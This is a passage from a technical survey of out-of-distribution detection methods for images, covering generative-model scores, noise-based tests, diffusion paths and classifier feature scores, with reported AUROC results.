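LID is the local intrinsic dimension, and a and b are thresholds. Static fails the first condition because its likelihood is low. An image of a house number passes the first condition but should fail the second because it is simpler than a typical photograph. The method therefore assumes that foreign images either have low likelihoods or are unusually simple. It could reject an ordinary photograph of an airplane against a clear sky.

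Kamkari and colleagues' method beat likelihood alone by a wide margin in their experiments, but estimating the dimension is difficult. For a flow, the estimate uses the full Jacobian matrix, which has about 9.4 million entries for a small colour image. Bomatter and colleagues consider this feasible for Glow but too computationally demanding for modern flow-matching models. For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues used an estimator whose values differ greatly from those of older estimators. They think the method still works because it depends only on how images rank by dimension.

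### Why a ratio can be the best test

All of these scores are defined without specifying a particular Q. If Q is known, the most powerful test at any false-alarm rate rejects the inputs with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma introduced earlier.

Rejecting an input x adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the power. For a fixed false-alarm rate, a test therefore has the most power when it rejects the inputs with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x).

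Rejecting inputs with low likelihood is also a ratio test, in which Q gives every possible image the same probability. Because q(x) is constant, the ratio is largest where p(x) is smallest. Images from this Q look like static, so with a perfect model of P, likelihood would be the best possible score for detecting static. Real models do detect it almost perfectly. House numbers look nothing like static, so the lemma gives no reason to expect likelihood to detect them.

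A ratio can fail badly if its designer guesses the wrong Q. If P is the standard normal distribution and the designer expects a normally distributed foreign source with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the ratio increases with x, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects only values above 1.645.

| Actual source | Power of the ratio test | AUROC of the ratio | Power of a test that rejects values beyond 1.96 on either side |
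|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, as expected | 64% | 0.92 | 52% |
| Mean −2 | 0.01% | 0.08 | 52% |

A correct guess gains 12 percentage points of power over the two-sided test, but a wrong guess loses almost all of it.

### A background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into a background and a "semantic" part, such as a shirt. In a PixelCNN++ trained on images of clothing, the black pixels around the object dominated the likelihood. The share of black pixels correlated with the log-likelihood at 0.85. Images of digits also contain many black pixels.

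Their remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood under the trained model, p, from that under a second model, p₀, which has learned only the background:

score(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

1. Train p on ordinary images.
2. Make copies of those images in which each pixel has a probability μ of changing to a random value. Train p₀, a model of the same design, on the copies.
3. Compute both log-likelihoods for the test input and subtract.

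If an image's object and background are independent and both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel in the likelihood ratio. The ratio then measures how much better p describes the object than p₀ does.

In the lemma's terms, the implied Q is a source of damaged clothing images. Digits don't come from such a source, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that the ratio will detect them. In the original experiments, the ratio still raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers against CIFAR-10.

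Ren and colleagues also tested DNA fragments of 250 letters. They trained the models on ten groups of bacteria known before 2011 and treated 60 groups discovered after 2016 as foreign. Here the background was largely the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

The method requires a second model and a choice of μ. For the clothing experiment, Ren and colleagues chose μ and the strength of regularization, which limits the size of the model's weights, by testing nine combinations on letters from NotMNIST. The AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.80. They also tried choosing without a foreign dataset, by testing on clothing images with 2% of their pixels altered. The combination they chose this way had an AUROC of 0.958 for digits but only 0.41 for the NotMNIST letters, which is worse than chance.

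In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found an even larger effect by changing only the brightness of the out-of-distribution images. They trained variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CelebA faces, using background models trained on images corrupted in different ways.

| Images used to train the background model | AUROC, faces at 0.2 times normal brightness | Normal brightness | 1.8 times normal brightness |
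|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

Each background model works on the kind of face where the other fails. The ratio test showed a similar pattern with the two normal distributions. Ren and colleagues had not tested their method on variational autoencoders, so these figures may understate how well it works with other models.

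### An image compressor as the background

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor. A good lossless compressor produces small files for simple images, so file size is a rough measure of complexity. The score is

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

where d is the number of values in the image and L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits, divided by d. At test time, the detector computes the likelihood, compresses the image and subtracts.

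For example, Glow's averages in the previous section were 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10 images. If a compressor used 2.6 bits per dimension for the house number and 4.5 for the CIFAR-10 image, subtracting these would give scores of −0.21 and −1.04. The house number would therefore be more suspicious, even though its likelihood is higher.

This is also a likelihood ratio, because a code that uses k bits for an image corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The compressor therefore acts as a general model of images, and the implied Q is a source of images that it compresses well. The method needs no second model, foreign images or tuning, but it needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for other kinds of data.

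Serrà and colleagues found that file size and likelihood carried much the same information. For telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, file size alone had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. Subtracting one from the other raised the AUROC to 0.950. For single-colour images, the subtraction raised it from 0.024 to 1.000.

The CIFAR-100 result, an AUROC of 0.736 with Glow, needs more caution because Serrà and colleagues compared out-of-distribution images with Glow's training images rather than with new ones. The same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for new CIFAR-10 images, which should have been indistinguishable from the training images. Some of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects the difference between training images and new ones.

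The compressor also matters. With a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Bomatter and colleagues later found that the correction with PNG did worse than chance for models trained on faces.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a complexity-corrected ratio to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods too, mainly through the low-noise steps.

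### Refitting the model to the input

Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections work less well with variational autoencoders, according to *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020). One likely reason is that these models give different image sets more similar likelihoods. The likelihoods of house-number and CIFAR-10 images differed by 1.40 bits per dimension under Glow but by 0.49 under a variational autoencoder.

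In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns an image into a distribution over latent codes, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood, called the ELBO. Likelihood regret is the amount by which this bound improves when the encoder is refitted to the test input:

score(x) = ELBO after refitting − ELBO before refitting

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x with the trained model.
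2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by repeated gradient steps to raise the ELBO for x alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate.

The encoder should already be close to its best setting for an ordinary image, so the improvement is small, but an unfamiliar image should leave more room for improvement.

The name is slightly misleading, because refitting the encoder does not change the model's true likelihood of x, which depends only on the decoder and the fixed distribution of codes. The ELBO equals that likelihood minus a penalty for the encoder's error in inferring the code. Regret therefore mostly measures how badly the encoder infers the image's code, and it can be large even if the likelihood is high.

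Xiao and colleagues describe likelihood regret as a likelihood ratio, but its alternative is different for every input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not apply because it requires an alternative fixed in advance. The score relies on the implicit assumption that the encoder works worse on out-of-distribution images than on new in-distribution ones.

In the original experiments, regret raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 for digits against clothing, and from 0.161 to 0.876 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. It needs no foreign images or second model, but it requires a separate optimization for every input. It is also hard to extend beyond variational autoencoders, whose latent code holds limited information and so restricts how much refitting can achieve. If every parameter of a large model could change, the model could fit almost any single image, and the score would be uninformative.

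Choi, Yoon and colleagues avoid the repeated optimization by estimating, from a single gradient, how much the model would change if x joined its training data:

score(x) = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood of x with respect to the model's parameters, and F describes how such gradients vary across ordinary images. An input is suspicious if its gradient points in a direction that is rare among ordinary images. In practice, the method approximates F and computes a score for each layer. It also works with Glow. In the brightness test, its AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.98.

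### Disagreement among several models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five models on the same images from different random starting points. Their score borrows a formula called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

score(x) = variance of log p(x) across the models − mean of log p(x) across the models

WAIC assumes that separately trained models assign similar likelihoods to ordinary inputs and differing likelihoods to out-of-distribution ones. The detector computes each input's likelihood under every model, so training and testing each take about five times as much computation as with one model.

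Choi, Jang and Alemi's method, WAIC, detected house numbers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 compared with 0.075 for a single Glow, even though they had argued that it should not work. When they fitted several normal distributions to high-dimensional Gaussian noise, WAIC scored the centre as the least suspicious point, just as the likelihood does. If house numbers have high likelihoods because they lie too close to the centre, WAIC should therefore miss them as well. They suggested that the likelihoods of house numbers depend heavily on a model's starting point and design.

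Two later groups could not reproduce this success with other models.

| Experiment | Models for colour images | AUROC, house numbers against CIFAR-10 | AUROC, digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018 | Glow | 1.00 | 0.77, with variational autoencoders |
| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | PixelCNN++ | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 | Flow matching | 0.33 | Not tested |

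WAIC also made almost no difference in the DNA experiment, with an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.626 for likelihood alone. Serrà and colleagues used the published 2018 figures for WAIC when they compared their score with earlier methods, so WAIC appeared to be the best method for detecting house numbers.

Bomatter and colleagues looked for the cause and found that likelihoods varied across their models about as much for CIFAR-10 images as for house numbers. They suspect that flow-matching models give more stable likelihoods than Glow does. If so, the variance that made WAIC work in 2018 came from the instability of the models used then.

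In the earlier Glow experiment, the log-likelihood of house numbers was about 2,280 nats higher on average than that of CIFAR-10 images. By a rough calculation, the score cancels this advantage only if the variance for house numbers is greater by 2,280, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 48 nats. That is less than 1% of a house number's total negative log-likelihood of about 5,100 nats, so a small change in how consistently the models train can reverse the result.

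Switching from nats to bits can change how two images rank, because it multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08.

The 2018 result may still be correct, because neither group repeated the experiment with Glow. But an operator can't assume that a new set of models will disagree more about foreign inputs, and testing the models on ordinary images alone can't confirm that they do.

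## Can one input be made to yield many observations?

A batch test needs several inputs from one source, and a detector that screens inputs to a classifier usually has only one. But a 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and several methods treat measurements within one image as if they were repeated observations.

For example, suppose that some transformation turns ordinary images into lists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, and foreign images into lists that differ only in that each value has a mean of 0.1. A single value barely helps to tell the two kinds of image apart, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.04. But for ordinary images the average of all 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.018. An average of 0.1 is therefore more than five standard deviations from zero, so one image is enough to detect the shift.

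This is consistent with the limit on single-sample tests. The total variation distance between the two kinds of image is 0.99, so one image already contains enough information to tell them apart. Averaging makes it possible to use that information without knowing Q in detail.

### Residuals as white noise

The difficulty is finding a transformation that makes the values independent. Wang and colleagues thought in 2020 that this might be too much to ask of an imperfect model, so they settled for white noise, a sequence of values with mean 0 and variance 1 that are uncorrelated but may depend on one another in other ways. Their test works as follows:

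1. Read the image as a sequence of d = 3,072 values and predict each value from the earlier ones.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value and rescale the result. These residuals should be white noise if the image came from P.
3. For each lag l, compute the autocorrelation ρ_l, which is the average product of residuals that are l places apart.
4. Add up the squares to get the Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the study of time series:

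Q_BP = d (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

If the residuals are independent, each lag adds about 1 to the total, but a correlation of only 0.1 at one lag adds about 31. For images, Wang and colleagues include only the lags that compare a pixel with those directly above it, because the other lags add mostly noise.

A typicality test misses residuals that alternate between two numbers, a and b, where a² + b² = 2, because it checks only their average square, which is exactly 1, as expected for ordinary noise. But residuals two places apart are identical, which adds about 3,000 to the Box–Pierce statistic.

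With PixelCNN++ making the predictions, a test trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces, compared with 0.16 and 0.88 for the likelihood. With a simple linear formula instead, the AUROC was 0.95 for house numbers and 0.67 for faces. Wang and colleagues concluded that if such a crude model can separate these image sets, the sets must differ mostly in low-level detail, so a good result on them is little evidence that a detector recognizes unfamiliar objects.

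They checked this with the CIFAR-100 images from classes unlike those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear formula, but it rose to 0.84 when they applied the formula to what a variational autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. On artificial images with subtler differences in content, the white-noise test no longer consistently beat the alternatives.

### Noise values as a sample

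Bomatter and colleagues test for full independence with a method they call Signal in the Noise, which uses a continuous flow as the transformation. A perfect flow run backwards turns images from P into standard normal noise, so they treat the list z from one image as D = 3,072 draws from a single known distribution. Statisticians have many tests for such a sample.

The first test asks whether the values have the right distribution. It sorts them from smallest to largest and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic:

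S_AD = −D − Σᵢ (2i − 1)/D × [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The sum runs from i = 1 to D, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. The statistic compares the share of values below each point with the expected share, giving extra weight to the tails. For a true normal sample, it averages about 1 and exceeds 2.49 5% of the time. A list of all 1s, which had the best possible typicality score in the previous section, scores 3,114.

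Sorting discards the order of the values, so this test cannot detect a pattern in their arrangement. The second test can. It uses a Fourier transform to break the list into waves of different frequencies and computes the power, or strength, of each:

S_CV = standard deviation of the powers / mean of the powers

For independent normal noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is about 1. A regular pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio. Sorting 3,072 standard normal draws in ascending order would leave the Anderson–Darling statistic unchanged but raise the ratio to about 18.

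To combine the two, the detector ranks each statistic among those of held-out ordinary images and takes the larger rank:

score(x) = max(F_AD(x), F_CV(x))

F_AD(x) is the share of held-out images whose Anderson–Darling statistic is no higher than that of x, and F_CV(x) is the same share for the power ratio. The score is the larger of the two, so one clear anomaly is enough for a high score. For example, an image at 0.70 on the first and 0.99 on the second scores 0.99. Adding up how rare the two values are instead, as DoSE does, lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 0.946 to 0.915.

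The method needs no foreign images, and the two statistics take almost no time to compute once the flow has run. Bomatter and colleagues compared it with five of the earlier scores, using flow-matching models throughout:

| Training set | Foreign set | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity correction | WAIC | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
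| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise has the highest AUROC in five of the six rows and is the only method that never does worse than chance. But its AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 is 0.671, which means it ranks about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

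The comparison leaves out the linear white-noise test, which produced almost the same results six years earlier. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it reached 0.95 for SVHN and 0.67 for CelebA. With CelebA as the training set, it reached 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for SVHN. The two groups prepared their images differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a good model of P is not needed for these four results. Bomatter and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100, which would have shown more about unfamiliar objects.

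Signal in the Noise tested altered CIFAR-10 photographs, with 19 kinds of alteration. Its method had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was much better than DoSE at detecting JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65) and coarse pixels (0.95 against 0.59). Its worst results were 0.60 for reduced contrast, where DoSE reached 0.70, and 0.64 for fog. The method's two statistics complemented each other, with the Anderson–Darling statistic responding more to changes in brightness and the power ratio more to motion blur and coarse pixels.

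### Plain backgrounds

Some ordinary CIFAR-10 images also got very high scores. Most had large areas of plain background, which remained visible as patches in the noise. A perfect flow would turn these images into ordinary noise too, so their high scores result from a flaw in the model. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net, the type of neural network they used, is the cause.

The problem seems to be wider than that. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (*There and Back Again*, 2024) studied diffusion models, which can also run approximately in reverse, from image to noise. They generated images from known noise, ran the models backwards, and compared the recovered noise with the original. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered values had a standard deviation of 0.34 in plain areas and 0.46 elsewhere, instead of 1. Neighbouring values were also correlated. The twenty strongest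 correlations within small patches averaged 0.38, compared with 0.04 in real noise.

Staniszewski and colleagues found the same pattern in flow-matching models and in a diffusion model built on a transformer instead of a U-Net. Most of the error in plain areas arose in the first tenth of the backward steps. Taking smaller steps helped only partly. For a model trained on ImageNet, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered the average correlation from 0.13 to 0.10. Bomatter and colleagues ran their flow backwards with a more accurate method, so their errors may well be smaller.

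The models had generated these images themselves, so unfamiliar content cannot explain the error. Even ordinary images do not yield 3,072 independent standard normal values, so the textbook threshold of 2.49 would not reliably control the false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold with held-out images does control it, but the error still reduces power. If some ordinary images have extreme scores, the threshold has to be higher, and more foreign images pass.

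Staniszewski and colleagues removed nearly all the correlation in two of their models by replacing the first 4% of the backward steps with random noise. They wanted to edit images, though, and this method may not suit a detector, since the added noise could also hide the traces that foreign images leave.

### The path from image to noise

Other methods take measurements along the path from image to noise. In a diffusion model, a network estimates the noise ε in a partly noisy image at each of many noise levels. A method can use these estimates to move a clean image step by step towards pure noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) proposed DiffPath, which describes the shape of this path. The size of ε at each step shows how fast the image is changing, and the change in ε between steps shows how sharply the path bends.

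The simplest version adds up the bending over all steps t:

s(x) = √( Σₜ ‖∂ε/∂t‖² )

It then measures how rare s is among ordinary images, as DoSE does with its statistics. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.965, compared with 0.856 for a statistic based on speed and 0.091 for the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

Using one number for the whole path misses some out-of-distribution inputs, as Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues would predict. Reversing the sign of every pixel value turns a photograph into its negative and mirrors the path, but leaves the path's speed and bending unchanged. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against its own negatives was 0.500. Heng and colleagues therefore built a second version with six statistics, which add up the first, second and third powers of ε and of its rate of change. Odd powers keep the sign, and the AUROC rose to 0.994 for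 negatives, but it fell from 0.965 to 0.856 for house numbers.

DiffPath can use the same diffusion model for every P. Heng and colleagues used one model trained on ImageNet for all their tests and fitted only the final density to the ordinary images. Over twelve pairs of image sets, the six statistics had an average AUROC of 0.850. A model trained on CelebA averaged 0.931, with most of the improvement on pairs that included CelebA. An earlier diffusion method that trains a separate model for each P averaged 0.945. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DiffPath reached only 0.58 with the ImageNet model and 0.59 with the CelebA model.

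Bomatter and colleagues point out that DiffPath relies on the model turning even foreign images into something close to ordinary noise, whereas Signal in the Noise needs them to become unusual noise. Both can be true of the same image if the noise is roughly normal but still contains measurable traces, though training guarantees neither. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) criticizes DiffPath because its frozen model only happens to give foreign inputs distinguishable paths, and proposes changing the training so that the paths differ. DiffPath still had slightly higher AUROCs in that paper's comparison.

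Jaziri and colleagues take many more measurements with their method, DISC. At each of several noise levels, DISC adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and compares the result with the noisy version. The comparisons cover pixel values, local structure, similarity as measured by another neural network, texture, and the balance of fine and coarse detail. DISC combines the results into one list and scores it with an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects points that are easy to separate from the rest.

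With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DISC averaged an AUROC of 0.826 across five kinds of foreign or altered images, compared with 0.753 for pixel error alone and 0.842 for the best classifier-based detector. With ImageNet, DISC scored 0.740 and the best classifier-based detector scored 0.653.

DISC's long list of measurements was most useful for telling different kinds of foreign images apart. In the ImageNet experiment, a small network trained on examples of each kind identified the right one 62% of the time from DISC's measurements, and 34% of the time from the combined scores of ten other detectors. With CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 71% with either. DISC takes much more computation than a detector that runs a network once.

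### A difference in resolution

Measuring an image in thousands of places also magnifies differences that nobody intended to test. DiffPath, the detector mentioned earlier, uses an ImageNet model that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so its developers at first enlarged only the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them. When they changed how they resized the images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA fell from 0.999 to 0.502.

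Heng and colleagues then removed the difference by shrinking the faces to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging both sets, which blurred them equally. The detector had responded to the blur and could not tell faces from animals and vehicles. The correction lowered the average across the twelve pairs from 0.942 to 0.850.

The first result was correct, since blurred and sharp images do come from different distributions. But an operator relying on the detector to flag unfamiliar objects might instead get a warning about a new camera. Blur affects nearly every pixel, so even a slight amount adds up over thousands of measurements, whereas an unfamiliar object may change few of the statistics the detector computes.

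### Altered copies of one image

The single-image detector in *CADet* makes its own repeated observations by altering the input. It uses the same network as their batch test, trained to recognize altered copies of the same photograph. Guille-Escuret and colleagues expected the network to do this less well for unfamiliar images, so that the representations of their copies would be less alike. The method works as follows:

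1. Make 50 copies of the test image by random cropping and flipping.
2. Compute m_in, the average similarity between pairs of these copies.
3. Compute m_out, the average similarity between these copies and altered copies of 300 held-out ImageNet photographs.
4. Combine the two:

score(x) = −m_in(x) − γ m_out(x)

The constant γ gives both terms the same variance across another 2,000 held-out photographs, so that neither dominates. Choosing it requires no foreign images.

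Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested two sets of unfamiliar objects and three kinds of adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The middle columns below, calculated from their reported averages, show how far each similarity falls below its usual value, in standard deviations measured on ordinary photographs.

| Test images | Fall in similarity among copies | Fall in similarity to held-out photographs | AUROC of the combined score |
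|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, unfamiliar objects | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| iNaturalist, plants | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial, PGD attack | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, CW attack | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial, FGSM attack | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

Comparing the copies with one another works well for adversarial images, whose small changes make the representation unstable. It contributes little for unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O, because copies of a clear picture can have consistent representations even when the object is unfamiliar. Most of the evidence for these images comes from the comparison with other photographs.

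The batch test gave an AUROC of 0.95 with three different plant photographs, compared with 0.83 from fifty copies of one photograph. It did better because it could detect the resemblance between plant photographs, which copies of a single photograph cannot reveal. The objects in ImageNet-O are more varied, so the batch test had no such resemblance to detect, and three photographs gave 0.65, compared with 0.82 for one.

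Guille-Escuret and colleagues also found that using fewer copies may reduce accuracy only slightly, as we would expect if the copies mostly repeat the same information. They consider the method's performance too low for real-world use with the network they tested.

### Many measurements of one draw

Coordinates, paths and altered copies all come from the same x, so the earlier bound on power still applies. That bound depends on the total variation distance for one whole input, however many measurements the detector takes and however much random noise it adds. With the earlier normal distributions, with means 0 and 0.5, measuring one draw a hundred times with a slightly inaccurate instrument gives a very precise value of x, but the power at a 5% false-alarm rate still cannot exceed 13%. A hundred separate draws would raise it to 99.96%.

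The measurements also contain no information about how the source varies. Suppose a camera freezes and sends the same ordinary photograph all day. Its output has a very different distribution from P, but the photograph maps to ordinary noise, follows an ordinary path and produces ordinary copies. A single-sample test that accepts the photograph once will accept it every time, although comparing two inputs would be enough to detect the repetition.

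A perfect model of P also does not determine the coordinates. Standard normal noise keeps the same distribution when we rotate the list of noise values in its 3,072-dimensional space, so a perfect flow combined with a rotation is another perfect flow that gives every image the same density. Suppose the first flow turns a foreign image into a list of ones, which has an Anderson–Darling statistic of 3,114. After almost any rotation, the same image becomes a list that looks like ordinary noise and passes both tests. This violates the principle in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a change of coordinates should not alter the verdict.

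Signal in the Noise probably works because training does not choose a rotation at random. Flow matching trains the network on straight-line blends of noise and images, so each noise value tends to stay linked to the pixel in the same position. The layout of a foreign image can therefore leave a visible pattern. The test depends on this tendency as well as on a good fit to P.

Gaussian Shading, a watermark for AI-generated images, is a real example of a source that cannot be detected from one input. Many image generators start from a list of random normal values. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) explains that Gaussian Shading, in its basic form, picks one "quadrant" of the noise space as a secret key and draws all its noise from there, which fixes the sign of every value in the list.

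Let P be the distribution of the generator's unmarked images and Q the distribution of its watermarked ones. Without the key, the fixed signs in a single list of noise values look like coin tosses, and the values look like a standard normal sample. The Gaussian Shading paper proves that, when the key is random, one image from Q has the same distribution as one image from P. No single-sample test can therefore beat guessing without the key, even if it recovers the noise perfectly. Someone who has the key knows Q and can recognize a single watermarked image.

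A watermark can be easier to detect from several images with the same key than from one. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* found that images marked with the same key resembled one another more than unmarked images did. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) examined 80,000 lists of noise made with one key and one message, and together they failed every test of normality. Two lists could be enough to detect the watermark, because each contains 16,384 values and their signs match in every position, while the signs of two ordinary lists match in about half.

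## What can a classifier or a pretrained feature space reveal about one input?

Many detectors reuse an existing neural network, usually the classifier they are meant to protect, instead of modeling pixels. The network turns an image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a common design), and a final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. A detector can compute its score from the logits or the features, usually with little extra computation.

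### Scores from the logits

The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest score, a baseline from 2016, is the maximum softmax probability. An input is suspicious if even its most probable class has a low probability:

score(x) = −max_c p_c

The energy score also takes account of how large the logits are:

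score(x) = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here are both scores for three images and a classifier with three classes:

| Logits for cat, dog and truck | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | −0.997 | −8.0 |
| 4, −2, −3 | −0.997 | −4.0 |
| 8, 8, 1 | −0.500 | −8.7 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it can't separate the first two images. The energy score ranks the second as more suspicious because no class gets much support. The third image, which might show a cat and a dog together, is the most suspicious of the three under softmax and the least suspicious under energy. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers turned to the energy score after finding that networks often give high softmax probabilities even to images very unlike their training data.

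### Scores from the features

Let h be the features of the test image, μ_c the average features of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix that describes how features vary around their class averages. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the closest class average, measured relative to that variation:

score(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the closest class average is (0, 0). An image with features (2, 0) scores 2²/4 = 1, while one with features (0, 2) scores 2²/0.25 = 16. Both images are 2 units from the average in ordinary distance, but the second scores higher because training images often differ from the average by 2 in the first feature and almost never do in the second.

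The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th closest training image in feature space. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class. For example, if the training images have a single feature with values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 5, a test image at 4.8 scores 0.2 with k = 1 and 4.5 with k = 2. A larger k prevents one stray training image from giving nearby test images a low score.

With k = 1 and a threshold of τ, this is the rule behind Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee, applied to features instead of pixels.

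### What the features add

The Mahalanobis score still involves a density, since it amounts to fitting a normal distribution to each class's features. But these features tend to leave out much of the detail that dominates the likelihood of raw pixels.

Li and colleagues give an example of how discarding information can help detection. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs and half show cats, with the dogs spread evenly over 1,000 breeds and the cats over 10. A model that records the frequency of every breed will make each dog look 100 times as unusual as each cat, while one that records only "dog" or "cat" will treat them equally, which is better if the aim is to detect other animals. Class labels provide this kind of prior knowledge about which differences matter.

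Labels seem to help most when the foreign images have textures similar to those of the training images but show different things. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, most of the generative-model scores described earlier had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.6. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report 0.87 for the softmax score of an ordinary classifier. For house numbers, the same classifier's AUROC was 0.91, slightly below the 0.946 of Signal in the Noise, which uses no labels.

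A network pretrained on a larger collection has also learned from images outside P, sometimes including those the test treats as out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues tested classifiers for ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other ImageNet classes. Detection was much better for models pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, which contains those other classes. This result is little evidence of how well a network would detect objects absent from its pretraining data.

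### Uncertain and unfamiliar are not the same as foreign

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from another distribution. Logits show whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose, and distances show whether the features are unusual. Training a classifier to assign labels also doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish inputs from another distribution.

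In one experiment, a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of new images correctly, but its Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, so the network mapped them close to cats in its feature space.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet-1K and an out-of-distribution set, an advantage no real detector has. This "oracle" still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC for ImageNet-OOD, even with the largest network they tried, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data. They call the shortfall irreducible, but that is too strong because a nonlinear rule might separate the same features better.

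Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because they use every feature. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given foreign set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for plants and animals from iNaturalist, so choosing the right directions requires knowing Q.

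Scores based on uncertainty flag some inputs from P and miss some from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure about them even though they come from P. The logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were often confident about pictures of stripes, a texture outside the 1,000 classes, and the scores detected these pictures at close to chance.

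A softmax score threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones, on average across 14 models and three sets of foreign images. The results were worse for text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 96% of examples based on image captions and 83% of examples adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

The usual remedies helped only in part:

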